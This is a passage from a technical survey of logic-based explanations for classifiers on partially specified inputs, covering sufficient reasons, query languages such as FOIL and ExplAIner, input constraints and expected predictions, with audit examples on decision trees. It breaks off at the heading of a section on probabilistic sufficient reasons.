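Béjar and colleagues prove that every sufficient reason for a partial instance is also a sufficient reason for any completion, with the same target T. These are exactly the completion's sufficient reasons that mention only specified features, because the definition imposes the same test in both cases. But a reason for T is weaker than a reason for one class. For a patient whose prediction is "probable", {platelets, white cells} explains why the tree predicts suspected dengue, but not why it predicts the higher grade of suspicion.

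A sufficient reason for a group supports a claim about all its members, but a contrastive feature set supports a claim only about some member. The set {platelets} means that the prediction can leave T when platelets and both unspecified features are free to change. Béjar and colleagues show this by raising platelets above 193 and setting neutrophils to a suitable value, such as one above 4.9. A patient with fewer neutrophils might need a change in both. They prove only that, for each completion, adding some of the unspecified features (possibly none) to the group's set gives a contrastive feature set for that completion.

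The difference matters for recourse. If a sufficient reason for refusal contains only features that people cannot change, nobody who shares those values has recourse, because every permitted change leaves the reason satisfied. This proves the "no member" reading without assuming any limits on how the other features can change. The converse is false, since people may also lack recourse because they cannot change the other features enough.

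A contrastive feature set alone never proves recourse, because it specifies features but not their new values, which may be unattainable. For the refused applicant at (2, 2), {x2} is a contrastive feature set even if x2 can rise by only 0.1.

### Shorter reasons for weaker claims

Béjar and colleagues tested the method on decision trees for five public datasets. For each tree, they picked a leaf and specified only the features on the path to it. They also chose a set of unwanted classes and asked which of the specified features guarantee that the tree predicts none of those classes.

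| Dataset | Unwanted classes | Nodes in tree | Specified features | Features in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | lichen planus | 51 | 7 | 2 |
| Student grades | grades from 0 to 13 | 287 | 6 | 1 |
| Car insurance risk | the grades for no risk | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Soybean diseases | rot diseases | 109 | 7 | 2 |
| Zoo animals | mammal | 41 | 7 | 2 |

The reasons are much shorter than the paths, and each is a fact about the whole tree. For example, two feature values are enough to guarantee that the dermatology tree won't predict lichen planus, whatever the patient's other features are.

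The table doesn't show how well the method works when the missing data affect the prediction. The features on a path determine the leaf, so every way of filling in the missing features in these tests gives the same class. Béjar and colleagues then widen the target from that class to any class except the unwanted ones. Part of the reduction may come from dropping conditions on the path that were never needed, and part from the wider target, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. It also reports one leaf per dataset and identifies the features only by number, so readers cannot judge whether the reasons make medical or biological sense.

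### Auditing a tree for meningitis

The second experiment deliberately leaves features unspecified. It uses a published decision tree that predicts whether a suspected case of meningitis is meningococcal disease. The tree considers three traits (whether the patient is over 5, sex, and zone of residence) and six symptoms (headache, vomiting, stiff neck, seizures, coma, and petechiae, which are small spots under the skin). Béjar and colleagues asked whether the tree could diagnose the disease in a patient with none of these symptoms.

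For each path that leads to the diagnosis, they left the patient's symptoms on that path unspecified and kept the other values. If those values still guaranteed the diagnosis, the symptoms were unnecessary. The algorithm then looked for a minimal reason.

One path in the tree has nine conditions, and vomiting is the only symptom present. The diagnosis stays the same when vomiting is unspecified. The sufficient reason consists of four values: aged over 5, male, living in zone 2 (an urban area), and no headache. The tree therefore diagnoses meningococcal disease in a boy or man who meets these conditions and has no symptoms.

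Two other paths give stronger results. Béjar and colleagues report that the tree gives the diagnosis to anyone over 5 who isn't vomiting. It follows that every symptom-free patient over 5 receives it, whatever their sex or zone. On the other path, age and zone alone are sufficient, so no symptom makes any difference. (The zone there must be a different one from zone 2, since otherwise the four-value reason would not be minimal.)

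The reasons also cover patients with symptoms. For people over 5 in the zone on the last path, the tree gives the same diagnosis with or without a stiff neck or seizures. The audit's conclusion would therefore still hold if the main example, a patient with no symptoms, were unrealistic. It may be, because a doctor wouldn't suspect meningitis in such a patient, so the tree might never be used on one.

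Béjar and colleagues suggest that unbalanced training data, the tree-building algorithm, or a missing critical feature may have caused the fault. They doubt that someone merely reversed the test for vomiting, because reversing it again would lead to the same conclusions. The flaw is hard to spot by reading the tree, especially on the nine-condition path, where vomiting looks like part of the reason for the diagnosis.

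### Do sufficient reasons extend to under-specified instances?

In the supplement to their 2026 paper, State and colleagues argue that logic-based explanations are undefined for under-specified instances because different completions can get different predictions. Their example is an instance with only x1 = 2 known and a tree that predicts class 1 if x2 ≥ 1 and class 0 otherwise. They do not cite Béjar and colleagues, who had published a definition three years earlier.

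Under the lender's rule, if x1 = 2 and x2 is unspecified, T = {refuse, approve}. Every prediction is in T, so the guarantee holds without fixing any feature, and the sufficient reason is the empty set. No contrastive feature set exists because no prediction lies outside T. The definition still gives an answer, but a useless one, which is why Béjar and colleagues set this case aside.

Suppose instead that the lender refuses totals below 5, sends totals from 5 up to 15 for manual review, and approves totals of 15 or more. With x1 = 2 and x2 at most 10, the total cannot exceed 12. T is now {refuse, review}, and {x1} is a sufficient reason for not getting immediate approval. This reason holds for every completion, even though the completions still get different predictions.

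| Outcomes | Known value | T | Sufficient reason for T | Splitting the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, approve | x1 = 6 | {approve} | {x1} | one piece |
| Refuse, approve | x1 = 2 | {refuse, approve} | empty | x2 < 3 and x2 ≥ 3 |
| Refuse, review, approve | x1 = 2 | {refuse, review} | {x1} | x2 < 3 and x2 ≥ 3 |

When completions disagree, sufficient reasons can still exist, but they explain less, and with two classes they explain nothing. This is a serious limitation of the set-valued approach, since loans, bail and most other decisions in the literature on recourse have two outcomes. Splitting the region by tree paths, as ReasonX does, still shows which completions get which decision.

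State and colleagues also object to sufficient reasons in general. An instance can have several, as the dengue patient does, and which one to report may be unclear. They add that computing them is generally intractable, which limits their use to some classes of decision tree. Béjar and colleagues' results show that the concern about intractability doesn't apply to finding a single reason in the trees they tested.

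Another objection is that ReasonX's algebra lets the user add constraints to an earlier answer. A minimal reason may no longer be minimal after a constraint is added, so each step would require a new minimisation. This is a good argument for leaving minimality out of ReasonX, but it is irrelevant to whether sufficient reasons can exist for partial instances.

Because ReasonX doesn't require minimality, its factual rule can include irrelevant conditions. The rule lists every condition on the path except those implied by other conditions on the path. For the nine-condition path in the meningitis tree, the rule would include vomiting, although the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

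An analyst could combine the two approaches by splitting the region first and then looking for a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the prediction in each piece. The conditions would have to include bounds such as x2 < 3, which the marker for "unspecified" cannot express.

### Inflated explanations

A sufficient reason fixes exact values, which tells a reader little when a feature is continuous. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give the example of a patient's height: a range from 1.75 m to 1.84 m is more informative than 1.825 m. An *inflated explanation* replaces each value in a sufficient reason with a set of values that includes it. Each set must be maximal, so that adding any further value would break the guarantee. In symbols, with Eᵢ for the set of values allowed for feature i,

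for every input x: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c

The algorithm takes a fully specified instance, finds a sufficient reason X, and then enlarges each feature's set of values, one feature at a time. For a categorical feature, it tries each other category and keeps it if the guarantee holds. For a numerical feature, it moves the lower and upper bounds outwards in steps.

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a grading model. A student's score is the higher of an optional project mark and a weighted average of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project scores 8. One sufficient reason for the B is a quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 8.

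To find how far the quiz mark can rise, suppose the exam and homework marks are both 10. The weighted average is then 0.3 × quiz + 7, which stays below 9 as long as the quiz mark is below 6.67. The quiz mark can also fall to 0, because the project alone keeps the score at 7 or more. The project mark can lie anywhere from 7 up to, but not including, 9. Moving in steps, the algorithm returns a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. (The paper gives 3.4 as the lower limit for the quiz in one place, but nothing in the model requires it.)

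In their experiments, Izza and colleagues found that most features could take a wider range of values, in some cases almost the full range. They report that this requires modest extra computation. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) proposes a more efficient method that uses optimisation to find the limits of each range.

State and colleagues cite inflated explanations as a preliminary step towards generalising sufficient reasons, but note that the input must still be fully specified. The user supplies one person's features and receives a description of a group, whereas an auditor usually starts with a group. The result can still help if the auditor's group lies inside the returned one, because everyone in the auditor's group then gets the same prediction.

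The order in which the algorithm widens the features may affect whether the explanation covers a whole group. For the refused applicant at (2, 2), widening x1 first gives 0 ≤ x1 < 3 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2. Widening x2 first gives 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x2 < 3. Only the second pair of ranges covers the whole group with x1 = 2 and 0 ≤ x2 < 3. Neither pair covers an applicant at (2.5, 2.4), whom the lender also refuses, because a separate range for each feature cannot follow a slanted boundary.

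### Impossible combinations and input constraints

The definitions so far quantify over every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. One impossible input with a different prediction is enough to make a set of features insufficient. The explanation then has to include an extra feature to rule out that input.

Gorji and Rubin (2021) give a medical example in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "the patient takes A and does not take B" is longer than necessary, because taking A implies not taking B.

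Their remedy is to treat the model as undefined on impossible inputs. For models with yes-or-no features, they prove that this is equivalent to explaining a modified model that gives every impossible input the prediction being explained, so existing algorithms work unchanged. Giving impossible inputs the opposite prediction, which may seem more natural, produces the longest reasons, because each reason must then exclude all the impossible inputs.

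In another example, a company uses a classifier to choose computer science graduates for interviews based on four courses: logic, probability, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. The classifier selects a student who took logic and knowledge representation but not the other two. Without constraints, the reason is that the student took both courses. However, the school requires every student to take probability or logic. It also requires probability for artificial intelligence, and either artificial intelligence or logic for knowledge representation. Under these rules, taking knowledge representation is a sufficient reason by itself. The company therefore interviews everyone who took that course, which the longer reason did not show.

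Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason found without constraints contains a reason that takes the constraints into account, so accounting for constraints can shorten reasons but never requires longer ones. For example, if one feature implies all the others, a reason with n features can shrink to one feature.

Béjar and colleagues extend this approach to partial instances. With ς(x) = 1 for possible inputs and 0 for impossible ones, a set X is sufficient if

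for every input x: if ς(x) = 1 and xᵢ = zᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) is in T

Constraints can also provide an explanation in the case that the set-valued approach leaves unexplained. Suppose x1 is an applicant's total years of work and x2 is the number of years in the current job, so x2 cannot exceed x1. If x1 = 2, then x1 + x2 is at most 4. If T includes only the classes of completions that satisfy the constraint, it shrinks from {refuse, approve} to {refuse}, and {x1} becomes a sufficient reason. For the fully specified applicant at (2, 2), {x2} is no longer a contrastive feature set, because raising x2 alone would make it exceed x1.

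Mistakes in the constraints have much the same effects as in ReasonX. A forgotten constraint can make a contrastive feature set depend on an impossible input, but it can at most make a sufficient reason longer than necessary. A false constraint can make a sufficient reason fail to guarantee the decision. In the course example, if the school exempts a student from the prerequisites, that student could take knowledge representation and still not get an interview. Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints have no exceptions, which is reasonable for logical relations between features but risky for rules that people sometimes waive.

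Constraints also make it harder to decide when two explanations are different. If exactly one of two features must be true, "the first is false" and "the second is true" describe the same people. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They discard redundant explanations by comparing their coverage, the set of instances that each one explains. Cooper and Amgoud also distinguish explanations that take every possible input into account from those based only on the cases in a dataset. Working from a dataset avoids having to write down the constraints, but the explanations are then guaranteed to hold only for the cases in it.

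## Query languages that ask about the whole model through partial instances

A sufficient reason explains the decision on one person or one partial description. An auditor may also ask about the whole model, such as whether an applicant's sex can ever change the outcome. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, present the latest in a series of logical languages for expressing such questions. Queries in these languages range over partial descriptions of inputs, much as a database query ranges over the rows of a table.

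### Partial instances and subsumption

Every feature has the value 0 or 1. A *partial instance* of a model with n features is a list of n entries, each 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ marks an open feature. If k entries are ⊥, the partial instance has 2ᵏ completions. For example, (1, ⊥, ⊥, 0) has four. A model with n features has 3ⁿ partial instances, 2ⁿ of them fully specified. With four features, there are 81 partial instances, and 16 are fully specified.

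A partial instance x *subsumes into* y, written x ⊆ y, if y has the same value as x on every feature that x specifies. So (1, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0), but (1, ⊥) ⊆ (0, 0) is false. When x ⊆ y, the group of people that x describes contains the group that y describes. For example, (1, ⊥) specifies fewer values than (1, 0) but covers more people.

Arenas and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a four-feature model drawn as a circuit. One rule consistent with all their results for this model is that it predicts 1 when x1 = 1 and either x2 = 1 or x3 = x4. Under this rule, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) has two sufficient reasons, (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) and (1, ⊥, 1, 1), because the model predicts 1 for all four completions of the first and both completions of the second. Leaving more features open breaks this guarantee. For example, the model predicts 0 for two of the eight completions of (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥), namely (1,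 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0).

Because x1 = 1 appears in both reasons, the paper calls it a *necessary feature* of this decision. Equivalently, changing x1 alone would reverse the prediction. The value x2 = 1 appears in only one reason, so it is *relevant* but not necessary.

### FOIL

Several of the same researchers introduced FOIL (first-order interpretability logic) in 2021. It has two basic predicates. Pos(x) is true if x is fully specified and the model predicts 1 for it, and x ⊆ y is subsumption. A query combines these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), and its variables range over all 3ⁿ partial instances. Two useful definitions are

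Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → y ⊆ x)

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y))

Full(x) means that x has no open features, since nothing can result from filling it in except x itself. AllPos(x) means that the model predicts 1 for every completion of x, and AllNeg(x) is the same for 0. With these, a sufficient reason takes two lines:

Suff(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y))

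Reason(x, y) = Suff(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬Suff(x, z))

Reason(x, y) means that y contains only values that x has, that those values guarantee the prediction for x, and that no smaller selection of them does. If x is (1, 1, 1, 1), Reason(x, y) is true for exactly the two partial instances above.

A procedure can check AllPos on a decision tree without going through every completion. It starts at the root, follows the matching branch where the feature has a value and both branches where it is open, and checks that every leaf it reaches predicts 1. Thirty open features have more than a billion completions, but a tree with 1,000 nodes needs at most 1,000 steps.

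### A query tied to no applicant

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* includes a query about the model as a whole:

Det(x) = ∀y (SameOpen(x, y) → (AllPos(y) ∨ AllNeg(y)))

SameOpen(x, y) means that x and y have the same open features. It depends only on the positions of the ⊥ marks, not on the values of the specified features. Det(x) is true if the specified features determine the prediction whatever values they take.

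Suppose x1 is a protected feature, such as sex. The auditor evaluates Det(⊥, 1, 1, 1). In the four-feature model, the result is false because the two completions get different predictions. Sex can therefore decide the outcome. If there are several protected features, the auditor sets all of them to ⊥.

One reversed prediction proves that a protected feature matters, but a sample of points cannot prove that it doesn't. Claims about recourse can likewise be settled in only one direction by a single case. For example, a model might have 30 binary features, with sex affecting the prediction only when 20 of the others have particular values, which happens in about one input in a million. An auditor who draws 10,000 inputs at random and switches the sex in each would have a 99% chance of seeing no reversal.

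*A Uniform Language* evaluates Det on a decision tree in polynomial time. The check compares each leaf that predicts 1 with each leaf that predicts 0. If the paths to the two leaves require opposite values of some unprotected feature, no change to the protected features can take a person from one leaf to the other. Otherwise, some possible input reaches one leaf or the other depending only on its protected features. A tree with 500 leaves has at most 62,500 such pairs.

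If Det is false, the input behind the result may describe an impossible person, so an auditor should check that input before calling the model discriminatory. If Det is true, proxies are still possible, as in the tests with ReasonX.

### Group recourse in the same language

The same predicates can distinguish the readings of "the group has recourse". In the four-feature model, let an output of 1 mean approval. Suppose people can set x4 to either value but cannot change the other features, and the group has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with x3 unknown. Anyone the model already approves counts as having recourse.

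| Reading | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No member has recourse | AllNeg(1, 0, ⊥, ⊥) | false |
| Every member has recourse | ¬AllNeg(1, 0, 0, ⊥) ∧ ¬AllNeg(1, 0, 1, ⊥) | true |
| One target works for all | AllPos(1, 0, ⊥, 0) ∨ AllPos(1, 0, ⊥, 1) | false |

Every member can get approval by matching x4 to x3, but members with different values of x3 need different values of x4. The quantifiers "for every" and "there is" replace the lists in the last two rows when many features are unknown. Unlike ReasonX's algebra, these languages have negation, so they can express the "every member" reading in general.

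### From FOIL to ExplAIner

FOIL cannot express every explanation that people want. Both sufficient reasons for (1, 1, 1, 1) are minimal, since removing any value from either would make it insufficient, but (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) is also the *minimum*, the one with the fewest values. Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL query can identify the minimum, even for decision trees.

Their proof uses a model that predicts 1 if every feature in at least one of two blocks equals 1. When all features equal 1, each block is a sufficient reason, and the shorter block is the minimum one. A FOIL query has a fixed number of nested quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"), so if the blocks are large enough, it cannot distinguish two blocks of equal length from two whose lengths differ by one.

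FOIL is also too hard to evaluate. Each alternation between the two kinds of quantifier, as in "there is an x such that for every y there is a z", tends to make a query harder. Complexity theorists sort such problems into levels, which together form the polynomial hierarchy. For each level, Arenas and colleagues construct a FOIL query that is at least that hard to evaluate on decision trees. Under standard assumptions, even a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, would not be enough to evaluate all FOIL queries.

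The later languages add one predicate and restrict the quantifiers. The new predicate, x ≼ y, means that y specifies at least as many features as x. With z ≺ y for "z specifies fewer features than y", the minimum sufficient reason is

Minimum(x, y) = Suff(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬Suff(x, z))

*A Uniform Language* presents DT-FOIL, which restricts quantifiers to the nodes of a decision tree. DT-FOIL is fast but cannot express the minimum (unless P = NP), so the paper adds two extensions, Q-DT-FOIL and OPT-DT-FOIL. ExplAIner, the 2026 language, drops the reference to nodes and treats AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates, which lets it cover other kinds of model. Its queries can use "for every" and "there is" over all partial instances, but cannot nest one inside the other. They can, however, freely nest "for every partial instance with exactly one specified feature", because there are only 2n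 such instances.

| Language | Expresses the minimum? | Cost on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL | no | some queries at every level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| DT-FOIL | no | polynomial time |
| Q-DT-FOIL, ExplAIner | yes | a fixed number of SAT calls to check an answer |
| OPT-DT-FOIL, Opt-FOIL | yes | a polynomial number of SAT calls to find an answer |

The number of SAT calls in the third row depends on the query but not on the size of the model. ExplAIner's guarantee holds for any family of models in which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. Besides decision trees, this includes certain logical circuits and two restricted kinds of formula, 2CNF and Horn. For formulas in general conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of "or" conditions that must all hold, AllPos is easy but AllNeg is not. The guarantee still holds for queries on these formulas that don't use AllNeg, such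 as finding the fewest features whose values must change to reverse a prediction.

Finding an answer to an ExplAIner query can be harder than checking a proposed one. Arenas and colleagues give a query for which finding an answer probably takes more than a polynomial number of SAT calls. The task is to choose values for some features so that, whatever values a second set of features takes, the remaining features can be set to give the prediction 1. Opt-FOIL avoids such cases by accepting only queries of the form "find a partial instance that satisfies this condition and is minimal in this order". To answer one, an algorithm finds any partial instance that satisfies the condition, then searches for a smaller one that also does, and repeats until none exists. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of features.

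A user can also look for a reason that two people share. For (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), a shared reason is (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥), which also covers everyone else with those two values. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) both get the prediction 1 but have no reason in common, because they share only x1 = 1 and x4 = 1, and the model predicts 0 for (1, 0, 0, 1), which also has those values. A list of people can therefore lead to a description by constraints only if the values they share guarantee the decision.

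### What the implementation has shown

The 2026 paper is about expressiveness and complexity, while *A Uniform Language* reports measured running times for a program that translates queries on decision trees into formulas for a SAT solver. The times were on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features, trained on random inputs with random labels. Finding a minimal sufficient reason took longer on larger trees, but the time to find the largest change that preserves a prediction seemed to depend only on the number of features.

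The program does not fully cover the two languages. The general method for evaluating formulas built from ⊆ and ≼ takes polynomial time in theory, but its constant factor is too large for practical use. The researchers instead wrote separate translations for the most common predicates, which were enough for every query in the paper.

They also trained trees with 500 leaves to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, with each pixel set to black or white depending on whether its grey value exceeded 70. Turning one pixel white reversed the prediction for an image of a 3, while inverting every pixel in an image of an 8 left the prediction unchanged. They take the second result as a sign that the model is somewhat insensitive to swapping black and white, though one image is weak evidence for that.

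The Det query showed that, in a tree trained to recognise the digit 1, a set of pixels around the centre determines the prediction for every possible image. A developer could therefore crop the borders without changing this tree's predictions. Part of this result follows from the tree's size. With 500 leaves, it has 499 tests, so at least 285 of the 784 pixels cannot affect its predictions.

### Populations and the quantification of a literal

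Darwiche and Marquis (2021) take a different approach to similar questions in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*. They call a partial instance a *population*. If population A contains every member of population B, then A is a *super-population* of B, and B is a *sub-population* of A. A classifier *decides* a population if it gives every member the same prediction. Otherwise, the population's decision is undefined.

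Suppose a lender approves people who have a job (z) and either savings (x) or a guarantor (y):

Δ = (x ∨ y) ∧ z

The lender approves (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and refuses the other five combinations. To explain the approval of (1, 1, 1), one can go through the super-populations formed by leaving some of its features open.

| Population | Members | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | approve |
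| (1, ⊥, 1) | 2 | approve |
| (⊥, 1, 1) | 2 | approve |
| (1, 1, ⊥) | 2 | undefined |
| (1, ⊥, ⊥), (⊥, 1, ⊥) and (⊥, ⊥, 1) | 4 each | undefined |
| (⊥, ⊥, ⊥) | 8 | undefined |

The largest super-populations that the lender decides in the same way are (1, ⊥, 1) and (⊥, 1, 1). These match the two sufficient reasons, a job with savings and a job with a guarantor. Darwiche and Marquis prove that this match holds in general. A super-population is "largest" if opening any further feature would leave the decision undefined.

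They compute the reasons without such a list, by *universal quantification*. A *literal* is a feature together with a value, so the feature X has the literals x (X = 1) and ¬x (X = 0). With Δ|x for the formula after setting X to 1, and Δ|¬x after setting it to 0, the definitions are

∀X·Δ = (Δ|x) ∧ (Δ|¬x)

∀x·Δ = (Δ|x) ∧ (x ∨ (Δ|¬x))

Quantifying the feature X selects the people whom the lender would approve whatever the value of X. Quantifying only the literal x is less strict, because it removes an approved person only if the approval depends on the opposite literal, ¬x.

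In the example, Δ|x = z and Δ|¬x = y ∧ z. Quantifying x gives z ∧ (x ∨ (y ∧ z)), which is Δ again, because nobody gets approval by lacking savings. Quantifying ¬x gives

∀¬x·Δ = (y ∧ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) = y ∧ z

This removes (1, 0, 1), who would lose the loan without savings.

To explain one person's decision, Darwiche and Marquis quantify all of that person's literals and call the result the *complete reason*. For (0, 1, 1), the literals are ¬x, y and z. Quantifying ¬x leaves y ∧ z, and quantifying the other two changes nothing, so the only sufficient reason is having a guarantor and a job. For (1, 1, 1), the complete reason is the whole formula (x ∨ y) ∧ z, which combines both sufficient reasons. The complete reason can be useful when a decision has too many sufficient reasons to list.

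If the formula is in CNF, as Δ is, quantification means deleting every literal that the person doesn't have. For (0, 1, 1), deleting x from (x ∨ y) ∧ z leaves y ∧ z. This takes linear time, but explaining refusals also requires a CNF for ¬Δ, which can be very large for some models. A decision tree provides both CNFs directly, since approved people fail at least one condition on every refusing path, and refused people fail at least one condition on every approving path.

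The method also works when the starting point is a population. Everyone with a guarantor but no job is refused, whether or not they have savings. The CNF for refusals is (¬x ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z). Removing both literals of X, because X is open, and ¬y, because everyone in this population has a guarantor, leaves ¬z. The largest population that includes this one and whose members are all refused is therefore everyone without a job. Darwiche and Marquis published this two years before Béjar and colleagues defined sufficient reasons for partial inputs, but only for populations whose members all receive the same decision. With two classes, this excludes the same case that Béjar and colleagues set aside.

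Quantification can also describe everyone whose decision depends on a protected feature X. Among approved people, they are

Δ ∧ ¬(∀X·Δ)

Darwiche and Marquis apply this to an invented university that considers five things: the entrance exam, grades, work experience, whether the applicant is applying for the first time, and whether they come from a rich town. The classifier admits 12 of the 32 combinations, and in six of these the applicant would be refused if the town were not rich. The formula also shows that anyone in this position who failed the exam has good grades and work experience. It therefore describes the people affected, whereas Det gives only a yes or no.

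### The cost of binary features

With yes-or-no features, a user can describe a group by "age ≥ 20" only if that is already a feature of the model's inputs. Adding it later can produce wrong answers, because the languages treat features as independent. Suppose a tree uses the feature "age ≥ 18" to approve everyone aged 18 or over, and an auditor adds "age ≥ 20" to describe a group. The group's completions then include people who are at least 20 but not at least 18. The tree rejects these impossible cases, so AllPos is false even though the tree approves every real person aged 20 or over.

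The auditor can repair this by giving the query the impossible combination as another partial instance, c, and ignoring its completions:

∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y) ∧ ¬(c ⊆ y)) → Pos(y))

This works for a few known conflicts, but thresholds produce many. If the lender approves when x1 + x2 is at least 5, and both features are whole numbers from 0 to 10, an exact translation needs ten binary features, "x1 ≥ 1" to "x1 ≥ 5" and the same for x2. Only 36 of their 1,024 combinations are possible. If x1 and x2 can take any real value, no finite set of thresholds reproduces the slanted boundary exactly.

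Relations between features are harder to express than bounds. The lender refuses all applicants with x1 + x2 = 4, but the narrowest partial instance that covers them requires only that both features be below 5. That covers 25 pairs of values, including ten that the lender approves, such as (4, 4). A longer query could list the five pairs that add up to 4, but the languages can't express the relation itself because they have no addition.

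Arenas and colleagues leave non-binary features to future work. Darwiche and Marquis show how to extend quantification to features with several separate values. For a feature X with values x₁ to xₙ, quantifying the literal xᵢ gives

∀xᵢ·Δ = (Δ|xᵢ) ∧ (xᵢ ∨ (Δ|xⱼ)) for every j other than i

Age in whole years can then be a single feature, which removes the impossible combinations of thresholds. A range of ages must still be written as a list of separate values, and a relation such as x1 + x2 = 4 as a list of pairs.

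## Weighting the open features by probability

In the query languages, AllPos is false whether the model classifies one completion in a billion as negative or half of them. Constraints treat all completions alike, however rare. A probability distribution over the open features gives common completions more weight than rare ones.

### The expected prediction

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, define the *expected prediction* for an input with missing values. With y for the known values, m for one way of filling in the missing ones, and F for the model's output,

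E(y) = Σₘ P(m | y) · F(y, m)

The expected prediction is the average of the model's outputs over every completion, weighted by how probable each completion is given the known values. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. If F is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the expected prediction is the probability of approval.

For the lender's applicants with x1 = 2 and x2 spread evenly between 0 and 4, the probability of refusal is 0.75. The constraints 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4 show only that both decisions are possible, and they show the same for every row of this table:

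| Distribution of x2 between 0 and 4 | Average x2 | Decision if x2 is set to its average | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | refuse | 75% |
| Density rises steadily from zero at x2 = 0 | 2.67 | refuse | 56% |
| Density falls steadily to zero at x2 = 4 | 1.33 | refuse | 94% |

A distribution with nearly all its weight above 3 would bring the probability of refusal close to zero. *Imputation* replaces a missing value with an estimate, often the average. Using the average here gives "refuse" in all three rows and hides the differences between them.

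As Khosravi and colleagues point out, filling in averages also ignores how the missing features depend on the known ones. It gives the expected prediction if the features are independent and the model's output is a weighted sum of them, but few classifiers output a weighted sum. Logistic regression, for example, turns a weighted sum s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a missing feature makes s either 1 or 5 with equal chance, the probability is either 73% or 99%, which averages to 86%. Filling in the feature's average gives s = 3 and a probability of 95%, which overstates the model's confidence.

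When F is a score, the expected prediction can also differ from the majority decision. Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.5, and 80% of a group's members score 0.4 while the rest score 1. The average is 0.52, above the threshold, although the lender rejects 80% of the group. An auditor who wants the group's approval rate should average the decisions instead of the scores.

### Computing it for logistic regression

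Computing an expected prediction is intractable in general. With an even distribution over yes-or-no features, it amounts to counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. Khosravi and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard for logistic regression even when the features follow a *naive Bayes* distribution, in which they are independent of one another within each class:

P(x, c) = P(c) · P(x₁ | c) · … · P(xₙ | c)

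Their way round this is to choose the distribution to match the classifier. For yes-or-no features, every naive Bayes distribution implies a logistic regression, since Bayes' rule turns the formula above into a probability of each class given the features. The reverse is looser. A naive Bayes distribution has 2n + 1 parameters and a logistic regression has n + 1, so infinitely many distributions imply the same classifier. The method picks the one that makes the observed data most probable. The factors for missing features then simply drop out:

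P(c | y) is proportional to P(c) × the product of P(yᵢ | c) over the known features

This takes linear time, but the result still depends on the distribution. The paper gives two naive Bayes distributions that imply the same logistic regression on two features. For a person whose second feature is 1 and whose first is missing, the first distribution gives the positive class a probability of 47% and the second gives 35%, so the classifier alone doesn't determine which figure is right.

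Khosravi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets by deleting features at random. In classification, it beat simple imputation in nearly every setting. On a set of DNA sequences with 60% of the features missing, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 76.6, compared with 66.2 for the best imputation method. The exception was census data with 80% missing, where it scored 73.5 and filling every gap with the feature's minimum scored 76.0. Random deletion is a favourable test, since in practice people may withhold their income because of how much they earn.

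### Computing it for decision trees

Decision trees are easier. Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, show that the expected prediction is a sum over the leaves. With θ for a leaf's prediction,

E(y) = Σ over leaves ℓ of θ_ℓ · P(path to ℓ | y)

ReasonX splits the group x1 = 2 into x2 < 3 and x2 ≥ 3. The formula weights the same two pieces by their probabilities, here 0.75 and 0.25. The calculation is fast if the tree doesn't have too many leaves and the distribution makes path probabilities easy to compute. It also works for weighted sums of trees, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

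The evidence for better predictions is preliminary, as Khosravi and colleagues acknowledge, and comes from one dataset on medical insurance costs. When values were missing only at prediction time, expected predictions had a lower error than filling in medians or using XGBoost's built-in treatment of missing values. However, XGBoost had been trained without missing values, so it always sent them down the first branch. When the training data had gaps too, expected predictions and XGBoost did equally well until about 40% of the values were missing. In that setting, adjusting the leaves' predictions to the distribution clearly improved on both.

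No distribution is necessary when the known values already determine the prediction. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) identifies such inputs by rewriting the tree as a logical formula. Their predictions match those the tree would make with the true missing values, regardless of why the values are missing. An analyst can therefore run this check first and use a distribution only for inputs whose prediction depends on the missing values.

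### Sufficient reasons that hold with high probability

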